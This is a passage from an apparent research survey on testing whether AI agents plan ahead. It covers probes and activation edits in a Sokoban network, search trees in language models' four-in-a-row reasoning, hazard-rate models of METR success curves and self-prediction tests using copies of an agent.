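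However, the thinking time the network needed on a level didn't correlate with the number of positions A\* had to explore, which is a natural measure of how much search the level requires. A\* is a standard search algorithm that explores positions in order of the estimated length of a solution through them until it finds a shortest one. The network may search with different rules of thumb, or it may not search in this sense at all.

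Early in some levels, DRC also took extra time by walking the player in a circle back to its starting point without touching a box, although each step lowered the score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles. When they forced the network to wait six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the player then followed the same path as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels, so the network seems to have needed the extra time rather than the movement.

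A tester could look for similar delays in other agents. An agent that rereads files before an irreversible command, but not before one it can undo, might be using the time to work out consequences. If a forced wait makes the rereading disappear, that explanation becomes more likely. A forced wait can have little effect on an agent that plans, since the agent may already take the time it needs.

### Reading and changing plans in the activations

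Two teams examined DRC with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted, for each square of the board, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Together, these predictions trace a route for each box. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. During forced thinking steps, the routes grew longer and matched the network's later moves more closely.

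A network may hold information that it doesn't use, so a successful probe doesn't show that the routes determine the moves. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by changing the activations. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. Without intervention, the network chose the short path. They then changed the activations to represent the squares on the short path as "never used" and the first square of the long path as part of the route.

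After this change, the player walked the long way and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer the researchers altered. For boxes, the success rate was 56% to 81%. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded about 30% of the time for the player and 4% to 32% of the time for boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues found a weaker but still substantial effect on ordinary hard levels, where a single change redirected a box as intended 49% of the time.

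Bush and colleagues also compared copies of the network saved during early training, and found that copies with more readable plans gained more from five extra thinking steps. Both tend to increase with training, so the correlation alone is weak evidence. Combined with the altered routes, it is good evidence that the benefit from extra thinking time and the internal plan belong to the same process.

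It is less clear whether the network compares alternatives, which internal planning requires. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it first marks a direct route, then replaces it with a longer one that works. They describe this as a search that extends routes forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw such revisions, but found no evidence that the network holds several complete plans at once or assigns a value to each. They conclude, with low confidence, that it doesn't generate several plans and pick the best. It could instead keep one plan and repair the parts that don't work. The Sokoban studies therefore provide stronger evidence of lookahead in the activations than of a comparison between alternatives.

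### When the thinking-time test misleads

An agent can look ahead without benefiting from extra thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network with no memory between moves, and it solved 97.9% of the ordinary test levels. A probe could read its planned box moves about as well as DRC's. The network's plan improves from one layer to the next within a single pass, but extra time doesn't help because the network would only repeat the same calculation on the same board. A tester who relied on thinking time would have concluded that it had no lookahead.

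Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the network of about 109 million parameters that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network takes one position as input and outputs a move without writing anything or searching through positions. Cruz swapped activations between similar positions and found that activations at squares involved in later moves affected the network's choice of first move. The effect reached as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but it was weak at that distance and depended heavily on the type of position.

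Cruz also found signs that the network compares lines of play, a comparison that is missing in Sokoban. In positions with two promising lines, disrupting the squares that mattered for one often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it had considered both before picking a move.

The size of the gain from extra thinking time is also a poor measure of how much an agent plans. As DRC's training continued, the benefit of forced thinking on medium levels peaked and then slowly declined, even though the network kept solving more of those levels. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it was getting better at deciding when to think. A tester comparing an early copy with a late one might have mistaken this improvement for a loss of planning ability.

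These results validate the test for small recurrent networks trained mainly on one puzzle. DRC has about 1.3 million parameters, and the squares of its memory line up with the squares of the board, which makes its plans unusually easy to find. In language models, by contrast, most extra thinking time consists of extra text. That text may improve only execution, as in the running-total experiments, but a tester can read it to check for lookahead.

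### Written search trees in a board game

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* examines what language models write while they play four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is much rarer online than chess, so a model is less likely to have memorized good moves.

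The researchers held a tournament among 27 models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 entrants whose full reasoning was available, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GPT-OSS. These 14 produced 9,696 reasoning traces.

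GPT-5 then converted each trace into a search tree. For example, if a model wrote that it could play square X, to which its opponent might reply at Y or Z, or play W instead, the tree had two branches, X and W, with two replies under X. GPT-5 was instructed to include only moves explicitly considered in the trace. A person did the same by hand for 140 traces. The two trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and matched completely in 75%, and GPT-5 did not systematically miss deep moves or invent extra ones.

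The trees were shallow, with an average greatest depth of 1.78 plies (a ply is one move by one player) and a range of 1.00 to 3.48 across models. Most of the writing therefore covered a model's own next move and sometimes the opponent's reply. The study cites *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), which estimates that people playing the same game plan 4 to 6 plies ahead, with more skilled players planning further ahead.

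However, researchers obtain the two figures differently. They can't observe a person's search tree directly, so van Opheusden and colleagues inferred it from the moves people made. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* describes their method, which assumes that players judge positions by simple patterns, such as two pieces in a row, and explore the most promising moves first. The human figure is the search depth at which a program that plays this way best reproduces people's choices. The figure for language models includes only the lookahead they wrote out, so it would miss any in their activations.

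How far people look ahead also depends on their experience with a game. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied people playing or judging board games that were new to them. A program that looks only one step ahead described them better than one that searches to a depth of about five. According to the paper's journal version, the deeper program is modeled on people who had already played four-in-a-row for hours. If the game was new to the language models, beginners may be the fairer comparison.

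People also plan further ahead when a problem requires it. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in puzzles that required planning depths from 1 to 8. Their first attempts best matched a planner that looked exactly as far ahead as each puzzle required. An agent's low average depth could therefore mean that most positions required no deeper planning. A tester can check by sorting positions by required depth and seeing whether the agent's depth rises with it.

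### Why more thinking won more games

Models that wrote larger trees won more games, though other differences between the models could explain this. But GPT-OSS-120B was run in the tournament at both medium and high reasoning effort, and the same network wrote larger trees and won more often at high effort. By the usual logic of the thinking-time test, this would count as evidence of planning.

The researchers then separated breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, from depth. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but depth had no detectable effect after controlling for breadth (p = 0.82). The analysis can't rule out a modest benefit from depth, because it included only 14 entrants and broader trees also tended to be deeper. Still, extra thinking could plausibly help by letting a model consider more first moves, without any deeper lookahead.

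Extra thinking time can improve a model's play without making it look further ahead. Suppose a model considers three squares and misses a fourth, where its opponent is about to complete a line. With twice the time, it considers six squares, finds the threat and blocks it. It has compared more possible actions but still looked only one move ahead. To attribute a gain to deeper planning, a tester has to show that extra time helps more when the decisive consequence is further ahead, with the number of options held constant.

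### Three ways to use the same tree

A model that writes about deep moves might still ignore them when it chooses a move. To test this, the researchers used several rules to predict each choice from the tree. Every rule scores a position by its patterns, adding points for central squares and for unblocked rows of two, three or four pieces, and subtracting points for the opponent's patterns. The rules differ in which positions they count.

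In the invented example below, a model considers two moves, A and B, and two possible replies to each. Higher scores are better for the model.

```
Move A: 5 now; then −2 or 3 after the opponent's reply
Move B: 3 now; then  2 or 4 after the opponent's reply
```

The myopic rule scores only the position right after the model's own move, so it prefers A, by 5 to 3. The full-tree rule starts from the last positions in the tree and works backward, assuming that the opponent chooses the reply that is worst for the model. That makes A worth −2 and B worth 2, so it prefers B. The discount rule mixes the two:

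value = (1 − γ) × score now + γ × value from deeper in the tree

It is the myopic rule when γ = 0 and the full-tree rule when γ = 1. In the example, A is worth 5 − 7γ and B is worth 3 − γ, so the preference switches to B once γ exceeds one third. Fitting γ to a model's real choices estimates how much its deeper predictions count toward those choices.

The myopic rule predicted choices better than the full-tree rule for all 13 entrants with enough usable data. The myopic rule alone was right on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the full-tree rule alone. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. In earlier work on people, however, tree search predicted moves better than the myopic rule did.

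The researchers checked their method by simulating players that followed each rule on the language models' own trees, which is close to using known-type controls. They then ran the same analysis on the simulated moves. It identified the right rule in both conditions for 12 of the 13 sets of trees, and the exception had only 211 turns. The method can therefore detect a player that uses its whole tree.

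The result is weaker when positions are scored differently. When the researchers replaced the patterns borrowed from studies of people with a more general set, γ was zero for ten models but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. At 0.44, a player in the example above would choose B. The myopic rule still did better than the full-tree rule for these models, but their deeper predictions may have had some influence on their choices.

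The full-tree rule can also compare moves unfairly when a tree is incomplete. Suppose a model writes down the most dangerous reply to its favorite move but dismisses another move without considering any reply. The rule then scores the favorite after that reply and the alternative before the opponent has moved. It may reject the favorite for that reason alone, even if the model used its lookahead sensibly. To get evidence that doesn't depend on a scoring rule, researchers have to change the reasoning itself.

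### Removing parts of the reasoning

For three of the models, the researchers cut passages from the written reasoning, gave the edited text back to the model and had it choose a move again without any new reasoning. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, had labeled each paragraph by its role and by how far ahead the moves it discussed were. The researchers always removed the final decision so that the tested model couldn't copy it. When they removed only that decision, at most 2.1% of moves changed.

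The table shows the percentage of moves that changed after larger cuts, with slashes separating the three models. The right-hand column is a control in which the researchers cut the longest passage about a move the model hadn't chosen.

| Edit | Reasoning about the chosen move | Reasoning about another move |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all of it | 32.0 / 38.8 / 60.2 | 1.2 / 0.0 / 0.4 |
| Put back paragraphs that mention only the model's own next move | 4.1 / 2.5 / 4.5 | 2.1 / 0.0 / 1.7 |
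| Also put back paragraphs about the opponent's replies | 3.7 / 2.1 / 2.4 | 1.7 / 0.0 / 1.7 |

The written reasoning clearly affected the choice of move, because removing the part about the chosen move often changed the choice and removing a different part almost never did. Nearly all of the effect came from paragraphs about the immediate move. Restoring those paragraphs alone brought back the original choice in more than 95% of cases, and adding the opponent's replies changed this rate by at most 2.1 percentage points.

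The models still picked the same move 40% to 68% of the time after every paragraph about it was removed. They may have found it again from the board, or from the opening paragraphs, which survey the threats before any move is mentioned. For models that considered only a few moves, the set of moves they wrote about already largely predicted their choice. The models may therefore make much of the decision before they start comparing moves in writing.

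The experiment shows that the models could make their final choice without the deep passages, but those passages may still have affected what the models wrote next. Suppose a model works through four plies, finds that its move wins, and then writes that the move looks strong. That last sentence mentions only the immediate move, so the researchers could have restored it without the analysis behind it. The model would then repeat its choice because the verdict was still in the text, even though it had reached that verdict by looking ahead.

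To close this gap, a tester can edit the lookahead where it first appears, delete everything after it and let the model continue reasoning. Changing a prediction is more informative than deleting it. Suppose the courier from the bridge-pass task has written out its route up to the crossing at stop 30. The tester changes one stop so that the written route stays on the west bank, where the pass is useless. If the courier still buys the pass, the written route didn't determine its choice, unless the courier noticed the change and traced the route again. The tester can check the new reasoning for signs of this. In other runs, the tester can change an irrelevant street name to see how often editing the text at all alters the decision.

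If the agent's choice doesn't change when the tester alters its written route, the agent may have bought the pass out of habit, or it may have worked out the route in its activations and written it down afterwards. The tester can detect a fixed habit by using matched routes that do and don't cross the river. An agent that chooses correctly on both, whatever the tester does to its written route, is getting the information from somewhere else.

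### Why a model might ignore its own predictions

As suggested for delayed payoffs, models may have learned to rely less on distant predictions. A model that predicts each ply correctly 80% of the time gets four plies in a row right only 41% of the time. Training that rewards wins could teach a model to ignore such predictions without making it stop writing them, since unused text may lower its reward little or not at all.

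The models may instead be unable to combine the information. To use a tree, a model has to remember its branches, find the opponent's best reply in each and carry the result back to the first move, possibly across thousands of words. The models may also have learned a simpler rule that works well enough, such as responding to the most obvious threat. In the tournament, models whose choices gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games, and most threats in four-in-a-row are visible without looking far ahead.

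A model may ignore its written lookahead because its predictions are unreliable, or because it can't use them to evaluate its first move. To find out which, a tester can use a search program to work out the opponent's best replies, insert them into the model's reasoning, and tell the model they are correct. If unreliable predictions were the problem, the model should now choose better moves. If it can't work back from the replies to its first move, it should improve only when the tester also states what each first move is worth.

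The tournament covers one game and models released in 2025 or earlier. It included some of the strongest models of that time from companies that hide their models' reasoning. The pruning experiment needs the full reasoning text and a way to make the model continue from an edited version, so outside testers can run it on open models but usually not on closed ones.

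## What the shape of a success curve can show

A success curve plots how often an agent succeeds against how long the tasks take people. Unlike the tests described so far, it needs only ordinary benchmark results, not specially built tasks or access to the agent's reasoning. METR has published tens of thousands of runs, and several researchers have tried to infer how agents fail from the shape of the resulting curves. Success might fall with task length differently if failures come from random slips than if some part of the task is too hard for the agent. But the shape also depends on the mix of tasks, and a single curve isn't enough to separate that effect from the agent's behavior.

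### How METR fits the curve

For a task that takes a person time t, METR models an agent's chance of success as

success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β, the slope, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On a logarithmic time axis this is the S-shaped logistic curve, so statisticians call it log-logistic. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the agent completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and a sixteenth when β is 0.5.

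Two numbers determine the whole curve, so results on easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while the estimated 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. Without failures on trivial tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A few careless mistakes on very short tasks can therefore change the slope, which is the part of the curve researchers have tried to interpret.

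### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest interpretation. A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it stays constant for every minute of human time, success falls exponentially:

success = 2^(−t / h)

If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is then ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data.

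This is the compounding formula from the supplied-plan tests, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But some subtasks may be decisions that require lookahead, so a constant hazard wouldn't show that an agent didn't plan.

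People's results didn't fit the formula as well. They succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours if the hazard is constant, but their actual rate was above 20%.

### A falling chance of failure

Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he was persuaded by an analysis in which Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

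success = exp(−(t / s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape of the curve, but k does not measure planning depth. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls during the task when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed task length doubles.

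If this pattern holds within a task, an agent that gets through the early part becomes less likely to fail. It may have chosen a sound approach at the start and then only had to carry it out, which would suggest planning. But a stepwise agent would show the same pattern if it learned from early error messages how its environment works.

The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

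| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The Weibull curve and METR's are almost the same for tasks of an hour or longer. When METR tested how well different curves predicted results not used in the fit, these two did about equally well. They differ most where data are scarcest. According to Ord, the Weibull fit puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length METR's curve implies.

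### One part that is too hard

An agent might instead fail because a single part of the task is too hard for it. Jacob Hilton describes this possibility in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a response to Ord's first paper. In his model, a longer task has more subtasks and is therefore more likely to include a very hard one. The task gets n_T random numbers, which represent the difficulties of its subtasks, and the AI model gets n_M random numbers from the same distribution. The AI model succeeds if its largest number is higher than the task's largest.

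Suppose the model has 60 numbers and the task has 15. Each of the 75 is equally likely to be the largest, so the model succeeds with probability 60/75, or 80%. In general,

success = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to the time a person needs, this is METR's curve with a slope of exactly 1. The fitted slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and most were a little below 1. Hilton points out that errors in the measured human times would flatten the curve. The slope for people was 0.56.

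The two accounts describe very different failures. In the database migration from the opening section, one agent might type every command correctly but miss the one difficult insight, that billing can't move without a compatibility layer. Another might always have the insight but mistype a table name once in a few hundred edits. If both have a 50% horizon of one hour, Hilton's formula gives the first agent an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks, and Ord's gives the second 84%. A tester would need about 340 independent tasks of that length for a difference this small to exceed the margin of error, and METR's whole suite has 228 tasks.

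At four hours the gap is much wider, 20% against 6%, but differences between tasks can close it completely. Suppose the second agent's failure rate per minute, λ, is constant within each task but varies from task to task, following an exponential distribution with an average of 1/h. Its average success on tasks of length t is then

∫ e^(−λt) · h e^(−hλ) dλ = 1 / (1 + t / h)

where the integral runs over all failure rates from zero upward. This is exactly the curve of the hardest-subtask model, even though the agent fails only through slips. Nor would a real hardest-subtask curve point to bad planning, because the hard part could be an obscure fact or an awkward piece of code that requires no lookahead.

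As Hilton acknowledges, Ord's account ignores recovery from small errors, and Hilton's ignores failures on subtasks other than the hardest. In reply, Ord suggests combining the two accounts in a model where the agent has to pass a series of subtasks of varying difficulty. But that would add parameters, and Hilton thinks the data are too noisy to estimate them.

### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

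Task heterogeneity, meaning differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, can also make the hazard appear to fall when it doesn't fall in any task. Suppose half the tasks at every length have a constant 50% chance of failure in each hour of work, and the other half have a constant 5% chance. Overall, the agent completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks, 49.1% of three-hour tasks and 43.9% of four-hour tasks.

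Most of the successes on longer tasks in these averages come from sturdy tasks, because the agent has usually failed the fragile ones. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable as it works if someone treats the averages as the progress of one typical task. They will calculate a 27.5% chance of failure in the first hour, 20.5% in the second, 14.8% in the third and 10.7% in the fourth.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He added that a constant hazard could hold for every task even if the combined results didn't show it.

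Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, re-analyzed METR's results with a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty separately from each AI model's ability. He found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times as long. For a task two standard deviations harder, the factor was about 23.

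This spread strongly affects the 80% horizon. Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty, but about 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. The second figure is lower because the hard tasks lower average success more than the easy ones raise it.

Errors in the human times account for part of the spread. A statistician who works with METR replied to Moss that many of the times are rough estimates, and that treating them as measured times exaggerates the differences in difficulty. His model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. METR finds that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so estimation error alone could make a one-hour task look like a four-hour one.

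The relationship between human time and difficulty can also distort the curve. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen let difficulty vary between tasks and between families of related tasks, and their fits predicted held-out results better than METR's formula did. They found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes described in the opening section. If a tester read that stretch as a hazard rate, the agent would seem almost never to fail between the 2nd and 30th minutes of a task. More likely, METR's 30-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for AI models as its 2-minute tasks.

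### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs give information that the curve lacks. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of equal length. It might have a 50% chance of success on every attempt, or it might always solve five of the tasks and never solve the other five. Either way, its success rate is 50% on average. But if it attempts each task twice, it succeeds both times on an average of 25% of tasks in the first case and on 50% in the second.

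Real agents fall between these extremes. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on each mixed task were 50%, it would succeed twice in a row on about 42% of all these tasks, which is much closer to the second case. Fithian and Nguyen found that an AI model's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Independent runs with the success rates predicted by METR's curve would have agreed in only about 60% of cases.

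Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses this agreement to estimate how the hazard changes within a task. He assumes that each task has its own difficulty, Z, and that all tasks share the same shape, k:

chance of success on one task = exp(−Z · (t / s)^k)

METR's fitted curve, S(t), is the average of this chance over all tasks of length t. Zhao proves that if the curve has slope β, it could have come from any k of at least β. With a slope of 0.8, for example, the hazard within each task could be falling slightly, constant or rising steeply. A similar result holds for Weibull curves, so Hamilton's estimate of 0.6 shows only that k is 0.6 or more. Researchers can't use such a curve to rule out a rising hazard within tasks, however precisely they measure it.

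To see what a second run adds, square the chance for one task. Doubling Z · (t / s)^k has the same effect as multiplying t by 2^(1/k), so the average chance of two successes in a row is

m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

Succeeding twice on a task of length t is therefore as likely as succeeding once on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. The longer task is twice as long if the hazard is constant (k = 1) and about 1.4 times as long if k is 2. The next table shows the result for tasks at the 50% horizon when the slope is 0.8.

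| Hazard within each task | One success | Two successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant, k = 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rising, k = 2 | 50% | 43% |

More agreement between runs points to a rising hazard. A rising hazard on its own would make success fall steeply with length, so if the observed curve is gentle, the tasks must differ a lot in difficulty. When they do, an agent that has solved a task once will probably solve it again.

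### What METR's repeated runs suggest

Zhao applied this method to both of METR's public datasets, which contain 170 and 228 tasks. He estimated 1/k for each AI model, so values below 1 mean the hazard rises. For GPT-5 in the newer dataset, the estimate was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.76. At that estimate, two successes on a one-hour task would be as likely as one success on a task of about 83 minutes. If the hazard were constant, they would be as likely as one success on a 120-minute task.

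Across several hundred combinations of AI model and method of analysis, Zhao found no 95% interval entirely on the side of a falling hazard. This removes the support that the Weibull fits seemed to give for falling hazards, though hazards may still fall. Zhao also cites a separate analysis of four successes in a row, whose results correspond to average 1/k values of about 0.61 and 0.63 in the two datasets. That analysis uses the same runs, so it isn't independent confirmation.

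The evidence for a rising hazard is less consistent. The table shows how many of the most capable AI models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, had an interval entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard.

| Runs and tasks included | Older dataset | Newer dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
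| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

In the newer dataset, the result disappears when the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times or only tasks with estimated ones. Smaller samples have wider intervals, but the estimates also moved toward a constant hazard. The median of 1/k for all eligible models was 0.66 with every task included, 0.78 with only measured times and 0.98 with only estimated times. Zhao suggests that the two groups may contain different kinds of tasks, or that errors in the human times may matter, but he can't tell which. Using only measured times also removes most of the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite, it had measured human times for 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

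The method depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. One is that runs of the same task are independent. If several runs start together on a faulty server, they may all fail, and the extra agreement will look like a rising hazard. Comparing runs from different batches removes this problem only if the batches don't share the fault. Zhao found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, but his check would usually miss a modest amount.

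The mix of difficulties must also be the same at every length, and the average curve must follow METR's formula. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes makes the second condition doubtful. Random errors in the human times work in the opposite direction, making 1/k look larger, so they could hide a rising hazard.

The hardest assumption to defend is that a long task behaves like a shorter one continued. METR's data don't include the same task at two lengths. Without this assumption, an estimate of k above 1 may mean only that a four-hour task tends to be more than four times as hard as a one-hour task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which tested ten models on tasks of four durations, gives a reason to doubt it. DeepSeek V3 failed early in 2% of the short tasks and 11% of the longest. A longer opening phase could explain part of that increase, but the longest tasks may also have been harder from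 the start.

The same experiment shows how easily a pooled curve can mislead. *Beyond pass@1* concludes that success falls faster than a constant failure rate predicts. For Qwen3 30B, success fell from 75.8% on short tasks to 22.2% on tasks about four times as long, below the predicted 33.0%. But the average for all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the same calculation predicts about 34%. The average then rose slightly, to 52.1%, on the longest tasks. The probability that an agent has avoided failure can't rise as a task continues, so unless the rise is chance, the longest tasks must have been easier in some other way.

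Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint. He discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text, and says that he personally checked the proofs and results. Readers can verify the two-run formula in a few lines. The reanalysis is harder to check, though Zhao has published the code. The paper's most reliable lesson is that a gently falling success curve doesn't show that agents become safer as they work.

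### One task at several lengths

To observe how the hazard changes within a task, a tester has to run the same task at several lengths. Zhao proposes running nested tasks repeatedly, where each longer version begins with the shorter one, and planting errors in some of the runs. For the courier's route, the short version would be the first 10 stops, the middle version the first 20, and the long version all 40.

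Suppose the courier completes the 20-stop version of one route in 67% of runs. Three kinds of hazard would then produce different results at the other lengths.

| Hazard | 10 stops | 20 stops | 40 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.6 | 77% | 67% | 54% |
| Constant | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| Rising, k = 2 | 90% | 67% | 20% |

A tester could distinguish the constant hazard from the rising one with 100 runs at each length, but would need several hundred at each length to distinguish the constant hazard from the falling one. Running a few routes many times is better than running many routes a few times each, because averaging over many routes would again mix easy tasks with hard ones.

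The tester should measure length by the number of stops the route requires, not the number of actions the agent takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. In a plot of success against actions taken, some runs would look long only because the agent was already failing.

Longer routes also add text to the agent's context, which can itself lower accuracy. The tester can pad the shorter versions with irrelevant entries so that all the prompts are equally long. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise varied the number of steps separately from the length of the context. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell geometrically, as it would if the failure rate per step were constant. The failure rate per step can therefore stay nearly constant when the tasks are uniform, although accuracy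 declined over time in the running-total experiments.

This separates planning from execution only if the tester also varies planning depth. In one set of runs, the bridge stays at stop 5 while the route grows from 10 stops to 40. In another, the route stays at 40 stops while the bridge moves from stop 5 to 15 and then 30. In this experiment, a courier can't cross the bridge without a pass, so failing to buy one at the depot ends the run at the bridge. Each route also has a matched version that stays on the west bank, so buying the pass is a waste.

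In a third set of runs, the tester plants a few deliveries to the wrong house in the agent's history and checks whether it makes more mistakes afterwards. The tester chooses errors that still allow the agent to finish. The table shows what four simplified agents would do.

| Agent | Longer route, bridge at stop 5 | Later bridge, 40 stops | After planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead accurately, slips at random | Success falls at a constant rate per stop | Choice at the depot stays correct | No extra mistakes |
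| Looks only 10 stops ahead, slips at random | Success falls at a constant rate per stop | Choice becomes unreliable once the bridge is past stop 10 | No extra mistakes |
| Always buys the pass, slips at random | Success falls at a constant rate per stop | Buys on both matched versions, wherever the bridge is | No extra mistakes |
| Looks ahead accurately, but errors lead to more errors | Success falls faster as the route grows | Choice at the depot stays correct | More mistakes |

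The first three agents have the same success curve when only the route length changes, although one plans over the whole route, one plans over part of it and one doesn't plan. Only the bridge and the matched versions tell them apart. The last agent plans just as well as the first but fails more often on long routes because of self-conditioning.

A rising hazard can come from self-conditioning or from an early bad choice that causes failure only later. Suppose the courier has a 1% chance of a fatal slip at each stop and, in 20% of runs, leaves the depot without the pass it needs at the bridge. If the bridge is at stop 30, about 1% of the remaining runs fail at each of the first 29 stops, then about 21% fail at the bridge. When a tester combines routes with bridges at various late stops, the combined hazard rises gradually and looks like self-conditioning, even though the extra failures all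 come from the mistake at the depot.

The same bad choice can also produce a falling hazard, depending on where the tester put the bridge. If the bridge is at stop 5, most failures come early and the runs that get past it look safe, even if the agent's ability to look ahead hasn't changed.

If the choice at the depot caused the late failures, giving the courier a pass at the start, as in the tests of delayed payoffs, removes them. If they remain and become more common after planted errors, self-conditioning is the better explanation. The tester can also log both the first wrong decision and the stop where the run failed, which shows directly how far apart they are.

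## Asking the agent to predict its own later actions

A tester can ask an agent what it will do k steps from now and check whether its answer is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has seen everything the agent has done so far. For example, a courier that settled on its route before leaving the depot should be able to say which street it will take at stop 10, and be right more often than the observer, whereas a courier that chooses each turn on arrival has no such choice to report.

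### Copying the agent

If the tester asks the agent directly and then watches it, the answer becomes part of the agent's context. An agent that has written "at stop 10 I will turn north" may turn north only because it rereads that sentence when it gets there. A stepwise agent can follow a written prediction like this as easily as a planner can.

To keep the question and answer from influencing the agent's later actions, the tester copies the agent at step t and asks the copy what it will do at step t + k. The original continues without seeing either, and the tester compares its action at step t + k with the prediction. The copy needs everything the original could use later, including its notes, the state of its tools and any hidden reasoning that the scaffold keeps between steps.

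The tester should ask about a decision, such as which bridge the courier will use, rather than about a numbered step, because one extra lookup would shift every later step number. In at least one condition, the copy of the agent should have to answer immediately, because if it can reason in writing first, it may work out a route that the original never considered.

Asking an agent to predict whether it will succeed is different from asking it to predict its later actions. A courier agent may correctly estimate an 80% chance of finishing its shift from the number of stops alone, without knowing which street it will take next.

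### What to compare the prediction with

Suppose the copy correctly predicts 70% of the original's choices ten steps ahead, and another model reading the same transcript predicts 45%. The agent has then shown some privileged knowledge, meaning knowledge of its own later actions that others can't get from the transcript. It would have shown little if the other model had predicted 68%. With 100 predictions from each, the 95% margin of error on either gap is about 13 points. A two-point gap would exceed the margin of error only with about 4,100 predictions from each.

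Another baseline is to always predict the agent's most common action. If the agent runs the test suite at 65% of the steps in question, this baseline will be right 65% of the time.

The tester can also ask a copy of the agent from a different run of the same task. If that copy predicts this agent's actions just as well, the predictions describe what the agent generally does rather than a course it chose in this run. The table gives invented figures for how often each predictor would be right about a junction ten stops ahead, where two streets are equally long. The other model can't see the agent's hidden reasoning.

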